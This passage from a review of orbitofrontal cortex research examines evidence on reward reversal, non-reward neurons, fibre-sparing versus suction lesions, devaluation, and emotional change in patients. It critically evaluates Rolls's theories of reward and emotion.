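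Fast reversal does not prove that an animal is using a rule, because a learning rate above 0.5 would also make the two values cross after one trial. Better evidence comes from how the monkey responds to the stimulus it has not yet tried again. The monkey got salt water when it last licked for blue. If it now tastes salt after licking for green, and then licks for blue the first time blue appears, it must have worked out blue's new value from what happened with green. Rolls, Vatansever and colleagues (2020) make this argument in *Rapid Rule-Based Reward Reversal and the Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex* and conclude that the animal must hold in memory a rule about which stimulus is currently rewarded.

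Monkeys sometimes behave this way. In one of Thorpe and colleagues' recordings, the monkey tasted salt on the sixth trial and licked correctly for the other stimulus on the seventh. People do it very reliably. Rolls and colleagues gave 21 graduate students a similar task for points. The students had practice but were not told the rules, and they switched after a single error in 181 of 189 reversals. Three other participants performed too poorly to be included in the analysis, so the figure describes people who had mastered the task.

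The evidence that single neurons follow a rule is weaker. The syringe neuron changed after one trial, but the monkey had just tasted salt from that syringe, so fast learning would explain the change. Fast learning would also explain the clearest example in the 1996 study, a visual neuron whose response to the square fell after one salty drop. The monkey kept licking for the square until the eighth trial. To show that a neuron follows the rule, its response to blue would have to change the first time blue appears after the error, before the monkey has tasted anything new.

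Calling this a "rule" may also overstate what the animal has learned. An animal that remembers the last stimulus and its outcome could learn, over hundreds of reversals, to lick for blue after green has failed, and some recurrent neural networks learn to do much the same. But the behaviour could not come from a learner that keeps a separate value for each stimulus and changes it only when that stimulus is followed by a new outcome.

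Rolls and colleagues also argue that rodents cannot reverse in one trial and that this ability is a primate specialisation. A fair comparison would have to test the same sense in rodents and monkeys, since even the monkeys were slow to reverse when the stimuli were odours.

### Neurons that fire when the reward does not come

Thorpe and colleagues tested 317 neurons during reversals and found four that fired when the monkey licked for the formerly rewarded stimulus and got salt water. One was almost silent while the monkey performed correctly, but about half a second after the error it began a burst that lasted about ten seconds, until the next trial. It did not respond to the taste of salt outside the task, or to the sight of a squeeze bulb used to puff air onto the monkey's face. Another of the four also fired when the experimenter disconnected the juice pump and a correct lick brought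 nothing, so the taste of salt cannot have caused that response.

Eighteen neurons, or 3.6% of those recorded, responded in at least one test in which an expected reward failed to arrive. Rolls calls them *non-reward neurons*, though their responses differed. Thirteen responded when the experimenter brought an object towards the monkey's mouth and then took it away, but only five of these responded solely when the object was a food. One of the five fired even when the food merely stopped moving closer, but not when the experimenter withdrew a syringe that had just delivered salt water.

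Rolls and Deco (2016), in *Non-reward neural mechanisms in the orbitofrontal cortex*, describe these neurons as signalling a negative reward prediction error, which occurs when an outcome is worth less than expected. They note that Rosenkilde, Bauer and Fuster, working in another laboratory, found similar cells, 10 out of 140, using memory tasks. But the neuron with the ten-second burst also fired, more briefly, after a good outcome, the first juice that followed a reversal. Thorpe and colleagues point out that both the missing reward and the first juice show the monkey that the rewards for the two stimuli have been swapped. This neuron's firing may therefore be better described as signalling a rule change than a missing reward.

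### How a missing reward could switch the rule

Deco and Rolls (2005), in *Attention, short-term memory, and action selection*, propose that a missing reward changes a signal held in short-term memory, and that this signal biases how the brain responds to each stimulus. In their model of reversal, two groups of neurons represent the two rules, "green is rewarded" and "blue is rewarded". The neurons within each group excite one another, so once a group starts firing, it keeps firing. This pattern is called an *attractor*. The two groups inhibit each other through a shared set of inhibitory neurons, so only one can be active at a time.

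While the neurons for the rule "green is rewarded" are active, they support the conditional neurons that respond to green as a reward. If the monkey then licks for green and gets no juice, the non-reward neurons fire and excite inhibitory neurons, which shut down the active rule neurons. When the inhibition lifts, both groups of rule neurons could start firing again, but the group that was just active is fatigued, so the other becomes active. The "blue is rewarded" neurons then support a different set of conditional neurons, and the monkey licks for blue the next time it appears. The monkey can switch after one error because no connections have to be relearned.

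Rolls and Deco later modelled how the non-reward neurons could detect a missing reward, using a simulated network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons. The sight of the rewarded stimulus makes a "reward" group fire, but the firing slowly declines as the group's synapses weaken. Juice restores the firing. Without juice, it continues to decline, and so does the group's indirect inhibition of a "non-reward" group, until random firing in the network is enough to activate the non-reward group. Salt water also activates the non-reward group, by shutting down the reward group directly. The non-reward group then sustains its own firing, which explains why the recorded neurons can fire for seconds after the event. The model also implies that these neurons should start firing later after missing juice than after salt water, which experimenters could test.

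The recordings fit the reversal model well, but they are not an independent test of it. Rolls and Grabenhorst (2008) base the mechanism on conditional neurons and non-reward neurons, both of which Thorpe and colleagues had found more than two decades before Deco and Rolls built the model. The crucial part of the model is its pair of rule groups, and the 1983 study's evidence for these is one neuron. It fired on both juice and salt trials, but only while the monkey was treating blue as the good stimulus. When the monkey chose wrongly for a while, the neuron's activity followed the mistake rather than the true pairing, as a rule neuron's should. But if continuous firing holds the rule in memory, that firing would have to last through the 8.5 seconds between trials. This neuron fired for only about a quarter of a second around the opening of the shutter, so it may have been reading out a rule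 stored elsewhere.

Brain imaging gives the model some indirect support. In the students' task, the right lateral OFC (area 12) and the neighbouring inferior frontal gyrus were more active on reversal trials than on ordinary rewarded ones. Parts of the cingulate, insular and parietal cortex were also more active, and the largest of these areas by far was in the parietal lobe. But students lost 25 points on a reversal trial and won 25 on a rewarded one, so each reversal combined a loss, a surprise and a change of rule. An expected loss of 5 points did not activate the lateral OFC in the same way, so loss alone is a less likely explanation, but this does not separate the effect of surprise from that of switching.

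The location of the non-reward neurons is a further difficulty. Many of the neurons that Thorpe and colleagues recorded were in area 13, and the non-reward neurons formed no clear group of their own. Yet Rolls, in *The orbitofrontal cortex and emotion in health and disease, including depression*, assigns non-reward mainly to area 12 and holds that damage to areas 11 and 13 does not impair performance on such tasks. If he is right, either the non-reward neurons in area 13 are not needed for the switch, or those in area 12 can produce it without them.

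### Frustration and anger

In Rolls's theory, frustration, anger and sadness result from missing rewards, so Rolls and Deco treat the non-reward neurons as part of the brain system that produces these emotions. They suggest that depression may arise when this system is too sensitive or stays active for too long, and that an underactive system may contribute to impulsive behaviour.

The neurons have some properties that would suit a role in emotion. Their firing depends on what the monkey expected as well as on what it got, and in some of them it continues for seconds after the event, as an emotion does. But the experiments related this firing to licks, tastes and the movement of food, and did not measure whether the monkey was frustrated. A monkey that has been through many reversals may treat a drop of salt water as a routine cue to try the other stimulus.

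In 1983, Thorpe and colleagues doubted that frustration explained the responses, because none of the 18 neurons responded in every frustrating situation. Rolls could reply that the whole population signals frustration, with each neuron responding in some of the situations, or that each reward has its own form of frustration. The second reply does not fit the neuron that fired when the pump failed, because that neuron did not respond when the juice stopped in a different task, in which the same monkey licked freely for the same juice. A signal for changing one's choice in a particular task would behave like this, and Rolls himself suggests that such specificity lets an animal reverse in one task without reversing in all of them.

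The recordings also don't separate anger from sadness. The neuron with the ten-second burst also fired when the experimenter took a syringe of juice away. After a reversal error, the monkey can get juice by switching to the other stimulus, but it can do little about a syringe that is out of reach. Rolls's theory predicts anger in the first case and sadness in the second, but this neuron responded to both.

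## Is the orbitofrontal cortex needed for reversal and for updating value?

Macaques do not need areas 11, 13 and 14 of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) for a simple reversal, in which the reward moves from one object to another, even though OFC neurons track the swap. They do need areas 11 and 13 to choose according to what a food is currently worth. These findings come from experiments using methods that spare passing nerve fibres. For decades, earlier lesion experiments had suggested that the OFC was necessary for reversal. Monkeys whose OFC had been removed by suction learned as quickly as other monkeys which of two objects hid food, but made far more errors once the experimenter moved the food to the other object. Many researchers concluded that the OFC restrains responses that are no longer rewarded, and explained the emotional changes after OFC damage in the same way.

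### Sparing the fibres

Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*, made excitotoxic lesions of areas 11, 13 and 14 in seven rhesus monkeys by injecting poison at about 92 points in each hemisphere, roughly 2 mm apart. Scans suggested that this destroyed 77% of the target on average, with a range of 64% to 96% across monkeys. Twelve monkeys without lesions served as controls. The same laboratory had already used almost identical reversal and devaluation methods to test three monkeys with suction lesions of similar size and position, and ten other controls.

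In the reversal task, two objects covered two food wells, one of which held half a peanut. The monkey had 30 trials a day until it chose correctly at least 28 times one day and 24 times the next. The experimenter then moved the peanut to the other object, and kept swapping in this way until the monkey had completed nine reversals. Monkeys with excitotoxic lesions reversed as quickly as the controls, while those with suction lesions made many more errors. In a trial-by-trial analysis, the excitotoxic group also benefited as much as the controls from each correct choice and each error.

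To measure fear, Rudebeck and colleagues placed food on the far edge of a transparent box with an object inside, and timed how long each monkey took to reach over it. Monkeys fear snakes even if they have never seen one, so they normally hesitate much longer over a toy snake than over a neutral object. Suction lesions of the OFC had reduced this hesitation in earlier work, but in this study monkeys with excitotoxic lesions hesitated as long as the controls did.

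The devaluation test was the only one that showed a deficit after both types of lesion. It measures whether a monkey avoids objects that lead to a food it has just eaten until full.

| Test | Suction lesion of areas 11, 13 and 14 | Excitotoxic lesion of the same areas | Suction of a narrow strip at the rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object reversal | many more errors | no deficit | many more errors |
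| Fear of a toy snake | reduced | normal | reduced |
| Choice after devaluation | impaired | impaired | not tested |

The strip lesions in the last column tested whether cut fibres had caused the impairment. Rudebeck and colleagues removed a 3 mm wide strip of cortex across the back of the OFC, near a bottleneck for fibres running between the frontal lobe and the rest of the brain. Two of the monkeys were former controls, and the third already had an excitotoxic lesion. All three had practised the reversal task, yet after the surgery they performed no better than monkeys that had lost the whole region. They also reached readily over a moving toy snake.

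This is strong evidence that most of the OFC is unnecessary for these tasks. The evidence that the fibres alone matter is weaker, because suction also removed the neurons in the strip. Those neurons may have escaped the poison in Rudebeck and colleagues' main experiment, since the strip lay at the rear edge of the injected area.

Suction and excitotoxic lesions of the OFC produced devaluation deficits of about the same size, although the suction lesions also impaired reversal severely. This is evidence against the idea that reversal is an easier task, which a monkey can manage with the quarter of the OFC that survived the excitotoxic lesions. If that were the explanation, the suction lesions should have produced the larger devaluation deficit.

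Fibre-sparing OFC lesions do impair reversal in marmosets and rats, which is harder to explain. *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals* notes that these impairments are transient. Rudebeck and colleagues add that they often affect only the first few reversals, whereas the deficit after suction lesions in macaques appears around the third or fourth reversal and lasts. They suggest that intact macaques may use the OFC a little for reversal but can manage with other regions when it is gone. Rolls can set aside the rat results because he regards the rat OFC as too different from ours, but he can't dismiss the marmoset results as easily, since marmosets are primates.

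### Where the cut fibres lead

Some fibres that pass through or near the OFC carry acetylcholine, a chemical that adjusts how neurons respond, from the base of the brain to other parts of the frontal lobe. Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, removed areas 11, 13 and 14 by suction on one side of the brain in three macaques. At least four weeks later, they stained the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides for an enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine. In all three animals, the front part of the cingulate had clearly less of the enzyme on the damaged side. There was no significant difference in the rear part or in the striatum, which gets most of its acetylcholine from its own cells.

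The anterior cingulate is plausibly involved because lesions there slow reversal in macaques, and damage within its main groove changes how they respond to a fake snake. But cingulate lesions impair reversal less than suction of the OFC does, so the lost fibres probably explain only part of the impairment after suction. Eldridge and colleagues did not test behaviour, since a one-sided lesion rarely has lasting effects. Their experiment therefore shows that suction damages these fibres, but not whether that damage impairs reversal.

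Sallet, Noonan and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function*, looked for the rest of the network by scanning macaques before and after they learned to switch their choices when rewards were reversed. Nine monkeys trained until they completed five reversals a day with at least 80% of choices correct. Ten controls learned to discriminate between stimuli whose rewards never swapped, and ten had no training. Compared with the controls, the reversal group gained grey matter in area 12, the anterior cingulate, the lateral prefrontal cortex, and a region where the rear of the OFC meets the insula. Resting activity in this OFC–insula region also became more closely coupled with that in the other areas.

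In two other monkeys, suction lesions of the OFC altered structure and activity in the same four regions. Sallet and colleagues concentrated on regions that changed in both experiments, so the match is partly due to selection. Growth during training, like a neuron's firing, doesn't show that a region is necessary. Still, the results suggest that a small cut at the back of the OFC may do so much harm because it disconnects several regions that work together. They also leave open the possibility that neurons at the rear of the OFC contribute to reversal. Sallet and colleagues suggest that the OFC of rats and marmosets may correspond to this rear part of the macaque's, which would help explain why fibre-sparing lesions impair reversal in those species.

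### Choosing by what a food is worth now

For the devaluation test, Rudebeck and colleagues taught each monkey 60 pairs of objects. One object in each pair hid a favourite food, such as peanuts in half the pairs and raisins in the other half. The monkey then ate freely from one of the two foods for at least half an hour and until it had taken none for five minutes. It then chose between objects that hid peanuts and objects that hid raisins. Control monkeys full of peanuts mostly picked the raisin objects, but monkeys with OFC lesions shifted their choices much less.

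The deficit is narrow. The monkeys with lesions had stopped eating the food when they were full, so satiety still worked. They also showed no sign of confusing the two foods when the experimenter offered them without objects on top. Rudebeck and colleagues conclude that these monkeys could not connect an object with the current value of the food it predicted. In Rolls's terms, they lacked an up-to-date expected value.

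This complicates Rolls and his colleagues' explanation of satiety, in which food stops being rewarding because synapses onto orbitofrontal neurons weaken with use. If food lost its value only at those synapses, a monkey without the neurons should have kept eating, or perhaps never wanted the food at all. However, the lesions did not reach area 12 and may have missed much of the taste area at the outer rear of the OFC. Signals from the stomach could also have ended the meal.

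Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015), in *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, temporarily silenced areas 11 and 13 separately. If area 13 was silenced while the monkey ate its fill of a food, the monkey later failed to avoid the objects that led to that food. It chose normally if area 13 was silenced only after the meal. Silencing area 11 had no effect during the meal but impaired the monkey's choices when done afterwards. Area 13 therefore seems to register that a food has lost its value, and area 11 to use that information when the monkey chooses. This role for area 13 is consistent with recordings, which show that it contains many of the neurons that stop responding to a food as the monkey fills up on it.

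Monkeys do not seem to outgrow the deficit. *Neonatal lesions of orbital frontal areas 11/13 in monkeys alter goal-directed behavior* (Kazama, Davis and Bachevalier, 2014) reports on monkeys whose areas 11 and 13 were damaged in the first week of life. They were tested at three to four years and again at six to seven, and still failed to adjust to devalued food. But they learned normally to fear a signal of something unpleasant, and to relax when another signal indicated safety. Like the snake test, this result separates the valuing of food from at least some kinds of fear.

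### Reversals with more than two values

A monkey choosing between two objects, one with food and one without, can reverse its choices without storing values, simply by repeating a rewarded choice and switching after an unrewarded one. Oyama, Majima and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior*, gave two macaques a harder problem. Five images predicted one, two, three, four or five drops of juice, and on each trial the monkey chose between two of them. At a reversal the order flipped, so the image worth one drop was now worth five, the image worth two was now worth four, and so on.

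Oyama and colleagues used this design in two tasks. In one, the images were new each day, and the monkeys took 30 to 50 trials to adjust to the reversal. In the other, the same five images always appeared, and after months of practice the monkeys adjusted within three to five trials. They chose well between images they had not yet tried since the reversal, so they must have inferred the new values from the ones they had sampled.

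Two learning models described the difference. In the experience model, the monkey updates an image's value only after choosing it, at a learning rate α. In the inference model, the monkey knows both possible orders, 1-2-3-4-5 and 5-4-3-2-1, and each surprise shifts its belief from one order towards the other, which changes the values of all the images together. The experience model fitted behaviour better with new images, while the inference model fitted better with familiar ones.

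Oyama and colleagues silenced areas 11 and 13 by using a virus to give the neurons there an artificial receptor that quiets them when a particular drug binds to it. Injecting the drug left the monkeys' initial learning intact but slowed their adjustment after a flip in both tasks, and α fell in both models. The drug had no significant effect on one monkey tested before it had the receptor, so a side effect of the drug is an unlikely explanation.

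The drug also had no significant effect on simple two-object reversal, which agrees with the lesion study. Other regions could take over the task in the weeks after a permanent lesion, but they do not have that time when a drug inactivates the OFC for an afternoon. Slow recovery therefore probably does not explain why monkeys with lesions showed no deficit on simple reversal.

Oyama and colleagues then put small amounts of the drug where the fibres from areas 11 and 13 end, which silences one pathway and leaves the others working. Blocking the pathway to the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, slowed adjustment only with new images, while blocking the pathway to the mediodorsal thalamus slowed it only with familiar ones. So the OFC seems to support learning from experience through the caudate pathway and inference through the thalamic one. Two monkeys are a small sample for such a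 clear division, and in one of them the effect of blocking the caudate pathway fell just short of significance when tested alone.

The inference result comes closest of all these findings to showing that a monkey needs the OFC to apply a rule about rewards. But it puts that ability in areas 11 and 13, whereas Rolls and his colleagues place rapid, rule-based reversal in area 12.

A card-sorting task gives conflicting results. In the monkey version, the animal matches a sample by colour or by shape, and the rule changes without warning once it is choosing well. Capkova, Ainsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating Frontal Lobe Lesion Induced Deficits in Rule Value Learning*, fitted a learning model to data from 18 monkeys with lesions in five different parts of the frontal lobe. The model had separate learning rates for rewarded choices and errors. Both rates fell in the three monkeys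 with OFC lesions. Anterior cingulate lesions impaired only learning from errors. Monkeys with lesions around the principal sulcus, on the side of the frontal lobe, updated the rules normally but were less likely to repeat a correct choice, as if they had trouble keeping the rule in mind.

Those lesions were all made by suction, so damaged fibres could again be responsible for the deficit. Loss of acetylcholine in the anterior cingulate would not fully explain it, because the cingulate lesions produced a different deficit. When Oyama and colleagues silenced areas 11 and 13 during a similar card-sorting task, performance did not change. They tested only one monkey, and the suction lesions also included part of area 14, but silencing is the cleaner method. Until someone repeats the task with fibre-sparing lesions, the 2025 result is weak evidence that OFC neurons are needed to learn the value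 of a rule.

### Crediting the right choice

Suppose a monkey chooses A three times, then B, and the choice of B brings juice. To learn correctly, it must credit the juice to B, even though it has chosen A more often. Walton and colleagues (2010) studied this *credit assignment* in three monkeys with suction lesions of the "lateral" OFC and three controls. The lesioned monkeys no longer reliably tied each reward to the choice that had earned it, and tended to credit whatever they had mostly been choosing. *Local and global reward learning in the lateral frontal cortex* later reanalysed these animals' data.

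On this account, the monkeys still learn from reward but credit it to the wrong object. This explains why they can learn a first discrimination, when they soon settle on one object, but struggle after a reversal, when their recent choices are a mixture of both. It also fits with Rudebeck and colleagues' observation that monkeys with suction lesions have trouble sticking with the new correct object after a reversal. A simple failure to suppress the old choice would not explain that trouble.

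The lesions in Walton's monkeys were mainly in areas 11 and 13, but Sallet and colleagues attribute credit assignment to area 12 and the neighbouring ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which the lesions may have damaged or disconnected. Eldridge and colleagues cite further studies in which macaques needed the ventrolateral cortex to learn tasks with probabilistic rewards. Credit assignment matters most in these tasks because a single missed reward may be due to chance and the monkey has to keep track of several past choices.

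Baxter, Gaffan and colleagues (2009), in *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task*, had found a similar division between the regions. Monkeys with ventrolateral lesions did badly at a task that rewarded them for following a strategy, but adjusted normally when a food lost its value. Monkeys with orbital lesions showed the opposite pattern. *Specializations for decision making in primate prefrontal cortex*, a talk summary from the University of Pittsburgh Brain Institute, describes the difference as one between desirability and availability, with the OFC tracking how much the animal wants something at the moment and the ventrolateral cortex tracking how likely the animal is to get it.

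### Reversal in patients

Patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes also have trouble with reversal. Rolls and colleagues reported in 1994 that such patients often failed to switch in a simple task with two pictures, much like the one their group had used with monkeys. Those who did worst also tended to have the greatest changes in emotion and social conduct. Fellows and Farah (2003) found a reversal deficit after damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the medial part of the orbital surface. Hornak and colleagues (2004) tested patients after surgery that removed tissue from known parts of the frontal lobe. Damage to the OFC impaired reversal. When patients with damage higher on the side of the frontal lobe had difficulty, it seemed to be because of problems with attention.

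None of these studies can separate the effects of OFC damage from those of damage to neighbouring fibres. Strokes and injuries destroy white matter along with grey, and surgical removal of part of the frontal lobe is close to a suction lesion. Eldridge and colleagues point out that the pathways near the OFC follow much the same course in humans and macaques, so patients may well have lost the same fibres as the monkeys.

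The correlation between impaired reversal and emotional change has the same weakness. Rolls took it as a sign that both problems come from a failure to learn when rewards change. But Rudebeck's strip lesions both impaired reversal and reduced fear of the snake, even though two of the three monkeys kept most of the OFC. The two symptoms can occur together in patients because one lesion cuts the fibres that both functions depend on, even if the OFC performs neither function.

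### What Rolls can keep

Rolls could explain this result by his division of the OFC, which assigns the response to missing rewards to area 12. He holds that lesions of areas 11 and 13 impair the response to devaluation but not the response to missing rewards. He would therefore predict normal reversal after the excitotoxic lesions, which stopped at the groove between areas 13 and 12. But the study he cites as evidence on areas 11 and 13 (Izquierdo, Suda and Murray, 2004) removed tissue by suction, and its monkeys failed at reversal as well as devaluation. He needs the excitotoxic result, which came from lesions that spared fibres, to support his claim.

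His evidence for area 12 comes from brain imaging and lesions. Most of the monkey lesion studies he relies on date from around 1970. In one, by Iversen and Mishkin, monkeys with suction lesions kept responding to the object that used to bring food. According to Eldridge and colleagues, the impairment after such lesions is temporary, and excitotoxic lesions of the same ventrolateral region do not impair ordinary object reversal. The objection to a role for areas 11 and 13 in reversal therefore applies to area 12 too.

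Macaques do need the ventrolateral region when rewards are uncertain, but this gives Rolls little support, because he and his colleagues argue that such tasks do not measure the one-trial, rule-based switch that interests them. He could fairly answer that ordinary object reversal does not measure it either, since monkeys take days to reach the criterion. The missing experiment is a fibre-sparing lesion of area 12 in monkeys that have already learned to switch after a single error. Without it, the claim that primates need the lateral OFC for rapid reversal rests on imaging, old suction lesions and patients with damaged white matter. In 2023 Rolls still cited lesions as evidence that the OFC is involved in reversal, and in 2025 he repeated that damage to it impairs "emotion-related learning".

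The evidence for his claim about value is much stronger. Monkeys cannot choose properly by a food's current value when the areas identified by the recordings are removed by suction, destroyed with toxins, temporarily silenced or lesioned at birth. Oyama's experiments suggest that these areas also update values after rewards change, at least when there are several to keep track of.

It is less clear whether the monkeys' emotions changed. Rolls lists reduced aggression towards people and a muted response to snakes among the effects of damage to the rear of the OFC, but that is where Rudebeck's small strip lesion was enough to reduce fear. When OFC lesions spared the fibres, fear of snakes was normal. Rolls's theory counts unlearned punishers among the main causes of emotion and holds that the OFC represents their value, so he could not easily reply that the amygdala handles fear of snakes alone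 because it requires no learning. A fairer test might use an emotion that depends on current value, such as disappointment at finding the wrong food under an object. The devaluation experiments came close to this, but they recorded only which object the monkey picked.

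## How do people's emotions change after orbitofrontal damage?

After OFC damage, some patients say they feel more emotion than before, some say they feel less, and others say they feel more of one emotion and less of another. As a group, they report more anger and less happiness than healthy people, and many have trouble telling what others feel. These findings support Rolls's claim that the OFC is important for emotion, but they fit less well with his explanation that patients get into trouble because they do not respond properly when an expected reward does not arrive.

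Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, recount the well-known case of EVR, a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. After surgeons removed a large tumour from above his eyes, his personality changed profoundly and he lost respect for social conventions. Early case reports of such patients also described blunted emotion and poor decisions (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017). Researchers often call the damaged area the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. This area includes the inner part of the OFC, the lower part of the frontal lobe's inner wall, and usually some of the anterior cingulate cortex, so researchers cannot attribute an effect in "ventromedial" patients to the OFC alone.

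### Head injuries and strokes

*Emotion-related learning in patients with social and emotional changes* (Rolls, Hornak and colleagues, 1994) compared patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes to patients with damage elsewhere. Many in the first group misread other people's moods, acted on impulse and seemed unconcerned about their condition. The most disinhibited were often verbally abusive, boastful or sexually uncontrolled. In 1996 Hornak, Rolls and Wade found that similar patients had difficulty identifying emotions from faces and voices.

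The link between reversal errors and disinhibition in the 1994 patients may reflect damage to shared fibres, but it could also arise because patients with more extensive damage do worse at everything. Head injuries in particular tear nerve fibres across wide areas of the brain. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, a 2026 systematic review, shows how little we can learn about location from such cases. In the case reports it covers, orbitofrontal damage appears most often alongside unstable emotion and disinhibition, but only four cases involved disinhibition, and two of those involved the OFC.

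### Thirty-five surgical patients

Surgery leaves smaller and better-defined lesions. In *Changes in emotion after circumscribed surgical lesions of the orbitofrontal and cingulate cortices*, Hornak, Bramham and colleagues (2003) studied 35 people who had lost part of the frontal lobe to surgery one to 22 years earlier, mostly for tumours or epilepsy. Six had OFC damage on both sides and six on one side. Four had damage on one side to the front of the anterior cingulate or to area 9 next to it, and eight had this together with OFC damage. The other 11, whose damage spared all these regions, were the comparison group. The researchers counted areas 10, 11, 12 and 25, in the numbering for the human brain, as orbital, although Rolls elsewhere assigns area 25 to the cingulate.

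Hornak and colleagues tested how well patients read voices by playing them 42 short, wordless sounds and asking which of seven labels, such as "sad" or "puzzled", fitted each one. A similar test used 120 photographs of faces, most of them blends of two expressions. A relative or close friend confidentially rated each patient's social behaviour.

Hornak and colleagues interviewed each patient alone about how their emotions had changed since the surgery. Patients said whether sadness, anger, fear, happiness and disgust had become stronger, weaker, more frequent or less frequent. A small change scored 0.5, a change 1 and a big change 1.5. They added the scores for the five emotions, counting increases and decreases alike, so the maximum total was 7.5.

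Averaging the individual patients' scores gives the following results, with the number of patients in brackets.

| Damage | Errors on voices, in standard deviations above the healthy average | Change in feeling (0 to 7.5) | Social behaviour (1 to 5, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 0.4 (9) | 0.5 (8) | 4.2 (10) |
| OFC, one side | 1.8 (5) | 1.8 (5) | 3.9 (6) |
| OFC, both sides | 1.7 (6) | 3.3 (4) | 3.1 (5) |
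| Cingulate or medial area 9, one side | 2.4 (4) | 5.2 (3) | 3.4 (3) |
| Cingulate or medial area 9, plus OFC, one side | 1.8 (8) | 3.1 (7) | 3.7 (8) |

Damage to one side of the OFC impaired people's ability to recognize emotion in voices as much as damage to both sides. Patients who did badly could still tell whether one person or two had been speaking, so the problem was specific to emotion. Two of the patients who did worst had only small lesions far back in the OFC, close to where small lesions in monkeys cut fibres that serve other regions.

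Faces were easier, and the groups did not differ significantly on them, though three of the five patients with damage to both sides who took the test did poorly. Some patients seemed to reason their way to an answer, for example by inferring sadness from a mouth turned down at the edges, which is harder to do with a sound.

Relatives said that patients with damage on both sides were less likely to notice or comfort someone who was sad, less close to their families and more impatient. But these patients were milder cases than those with head injuries, and they had good manners and showed emotion appropriately in public. Hornak and colleagues chose the 12 of 30 questions on which these patients differed most from the comparison group, then tested whether the two groups differed on those 12. Chance differences would have influenced which questions were chosen, so the reported probability of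 0.0015 is too low and overstates the evidence for a social difference.

### More feeling or less?

Four patients with OFC damage on both sides answered the questions about feeling, and all four reported substantial change. Three of them had very little damage to the inner wall of the frontal lobe, so their reports are the best evidence that damage to the OFC itself, or to the fibres beneath it, can alter how people feel. But one of the four reported only increases, another only decreases, and the other two a mixture.

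The largest changes followed damage to the cingulate or medial area 9, even when only one side was damaged. Patients with damage there reported increases in emotion about twice as often as decreases. Seven of the ten said sad events affected them much more than before, and many cried more easily. Five reported more happiness as well as more sadness. One took far more pleasure in nature and music, and another described excitement that could "swing quickly into sadness". Rolls's scheme, which places the cingulate one tier after the OFC, does not obviously explain why losing part of the cingulate on one side would change feelings more than losing the OFC on both.

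Hornak and colleagues conclude that OFC damage must affect both sides to change feelings significantly. If so, the intact side can probably compensate, though evidently not for reading voices. But the evidence for a difference between one-sided and two-sided damage is weak. One of the five patients with damage on one side scored 3.5, as high as anyone with damage on both, and a rank test on the nine scores gives a p-value of about 0.1, which is not significant.

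Jenkins, Andrewes and colleagues (2016), in *Emotional reactivity following surgery to the prefrontal cortex*, disagree with that conclusion. They gave a slightly longer version of the interview to 27 patients within a year of frontal lobe surgery and to 26 people who had had spinal surgery. The seven patients with OFC damage reported significantly more change than the spinal patients, and Jenkins and colleagues argue that damage on one side is enough. The patients with cingulate damage did not differ significantly from the spinal group, but there were only four of them, and their lesions did not extend as far down as some in the earlier study.

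The spinal patients, who served as controls, reported an average change of about 1.6 points despite having no brain damage. A serious operation, with the illness and worry around it, may be enough to make people feel that their emotions have changed. Asking patients to compare their present feelings with those of many years ago also adds error, and the poor insight that often follows frontal damage may add more. Hornak and colleagues point out that relatives also noticed more problems in the groups that reported more change. This supports the differences between groups, but relatives rated conduct, which can change without a change in feeling.

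### Watching emotion as it happens

Jenkins and colleagues also showed their patients 16 short film clips chosen to produce amusement, happiness, anger, disgust, fear, sadness or no particular emotion. After each clip, the patients rated what they felt. Judges who did not know each patient's group scored the patients' facial expressions from video, and electrodes recorded the patients' heartbeats.

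The patients with OFC damage rated their feelings much as the spinal patients did, but their faces showed less positive emotion during the happy and amusing clips. The average intensity was 1.7, compared with 2.3 in the spinal group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. After adjustment for resting rates, the hearts of the patients with OFC damage beat about 70 times a minute during emotional clips, compared with about 74 in the spinal group. Jenkins and colleagues do not report heart rates for the neutral clips, so the slower rate may have been related to watching films more than to emotion.

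Five patients with damage to both the OFC and the cingulate instead reported stronger negative feelings after the unpleasant clips, and their heart rhythms during some clips suggested more arousal. The difference in feeling was no longer significant after controlling for lesion size and differences in attention and reading. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat "ventromedial" patients as people with larger OFC lesions, since adding cingulate damage may reverse an effect rather than increase it.

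The patients with OFC damage reported the most emotional change since surgery, yet they reported normal feelings when they watched emotional films. Perhaps films are too simple to reveal the change. A sad film makes nearly everyone sad without the viewer having to do anything, whereas in daily life emotions depend on what a person wants, expects and can do. Alternatively, the interview may have picked up a change in the patients' lives rather than in their capacity for emotion.

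Other work on ventromedial damage has found a similar mixture. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that these patients generally express less emotion, and that their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rises less when they see emotional pictures. Yet experiments put them in a bad mood more easily, and they react more strongly than other people, mostly with anger, when a task doesn't go the way they want.

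### Do patients fail to register a missing reward?

Anger after orbitofrontal damage is a problem for Rolls's explanation. If the OFC's non-reward neurons help produce frustration and anger, a person who has lost them should be harder to frustrate.

Berlin, Rolls and Kischka (2004), in *Impulsivity, time perception, emotion and reinforcement sensitivity in patients with orbitofrontal cortex lesions*, asked 23 patients with OFC damage, 20 with other frontal damage and 39 healthy people how often they felt each of five emotions in daily life. The OFC patients reported more anger, averaging 1.4 against 0.74 in both other groups, and less happiness, averaging 1.7 against 2.1 in healthy people. Sadness, fear and disgust did not differ between the groups. Only three of the 23 OFC patients had damage confined to the OFC. Some had also taken part in the 2003 study, so the two studies are not fully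 independent evidence.

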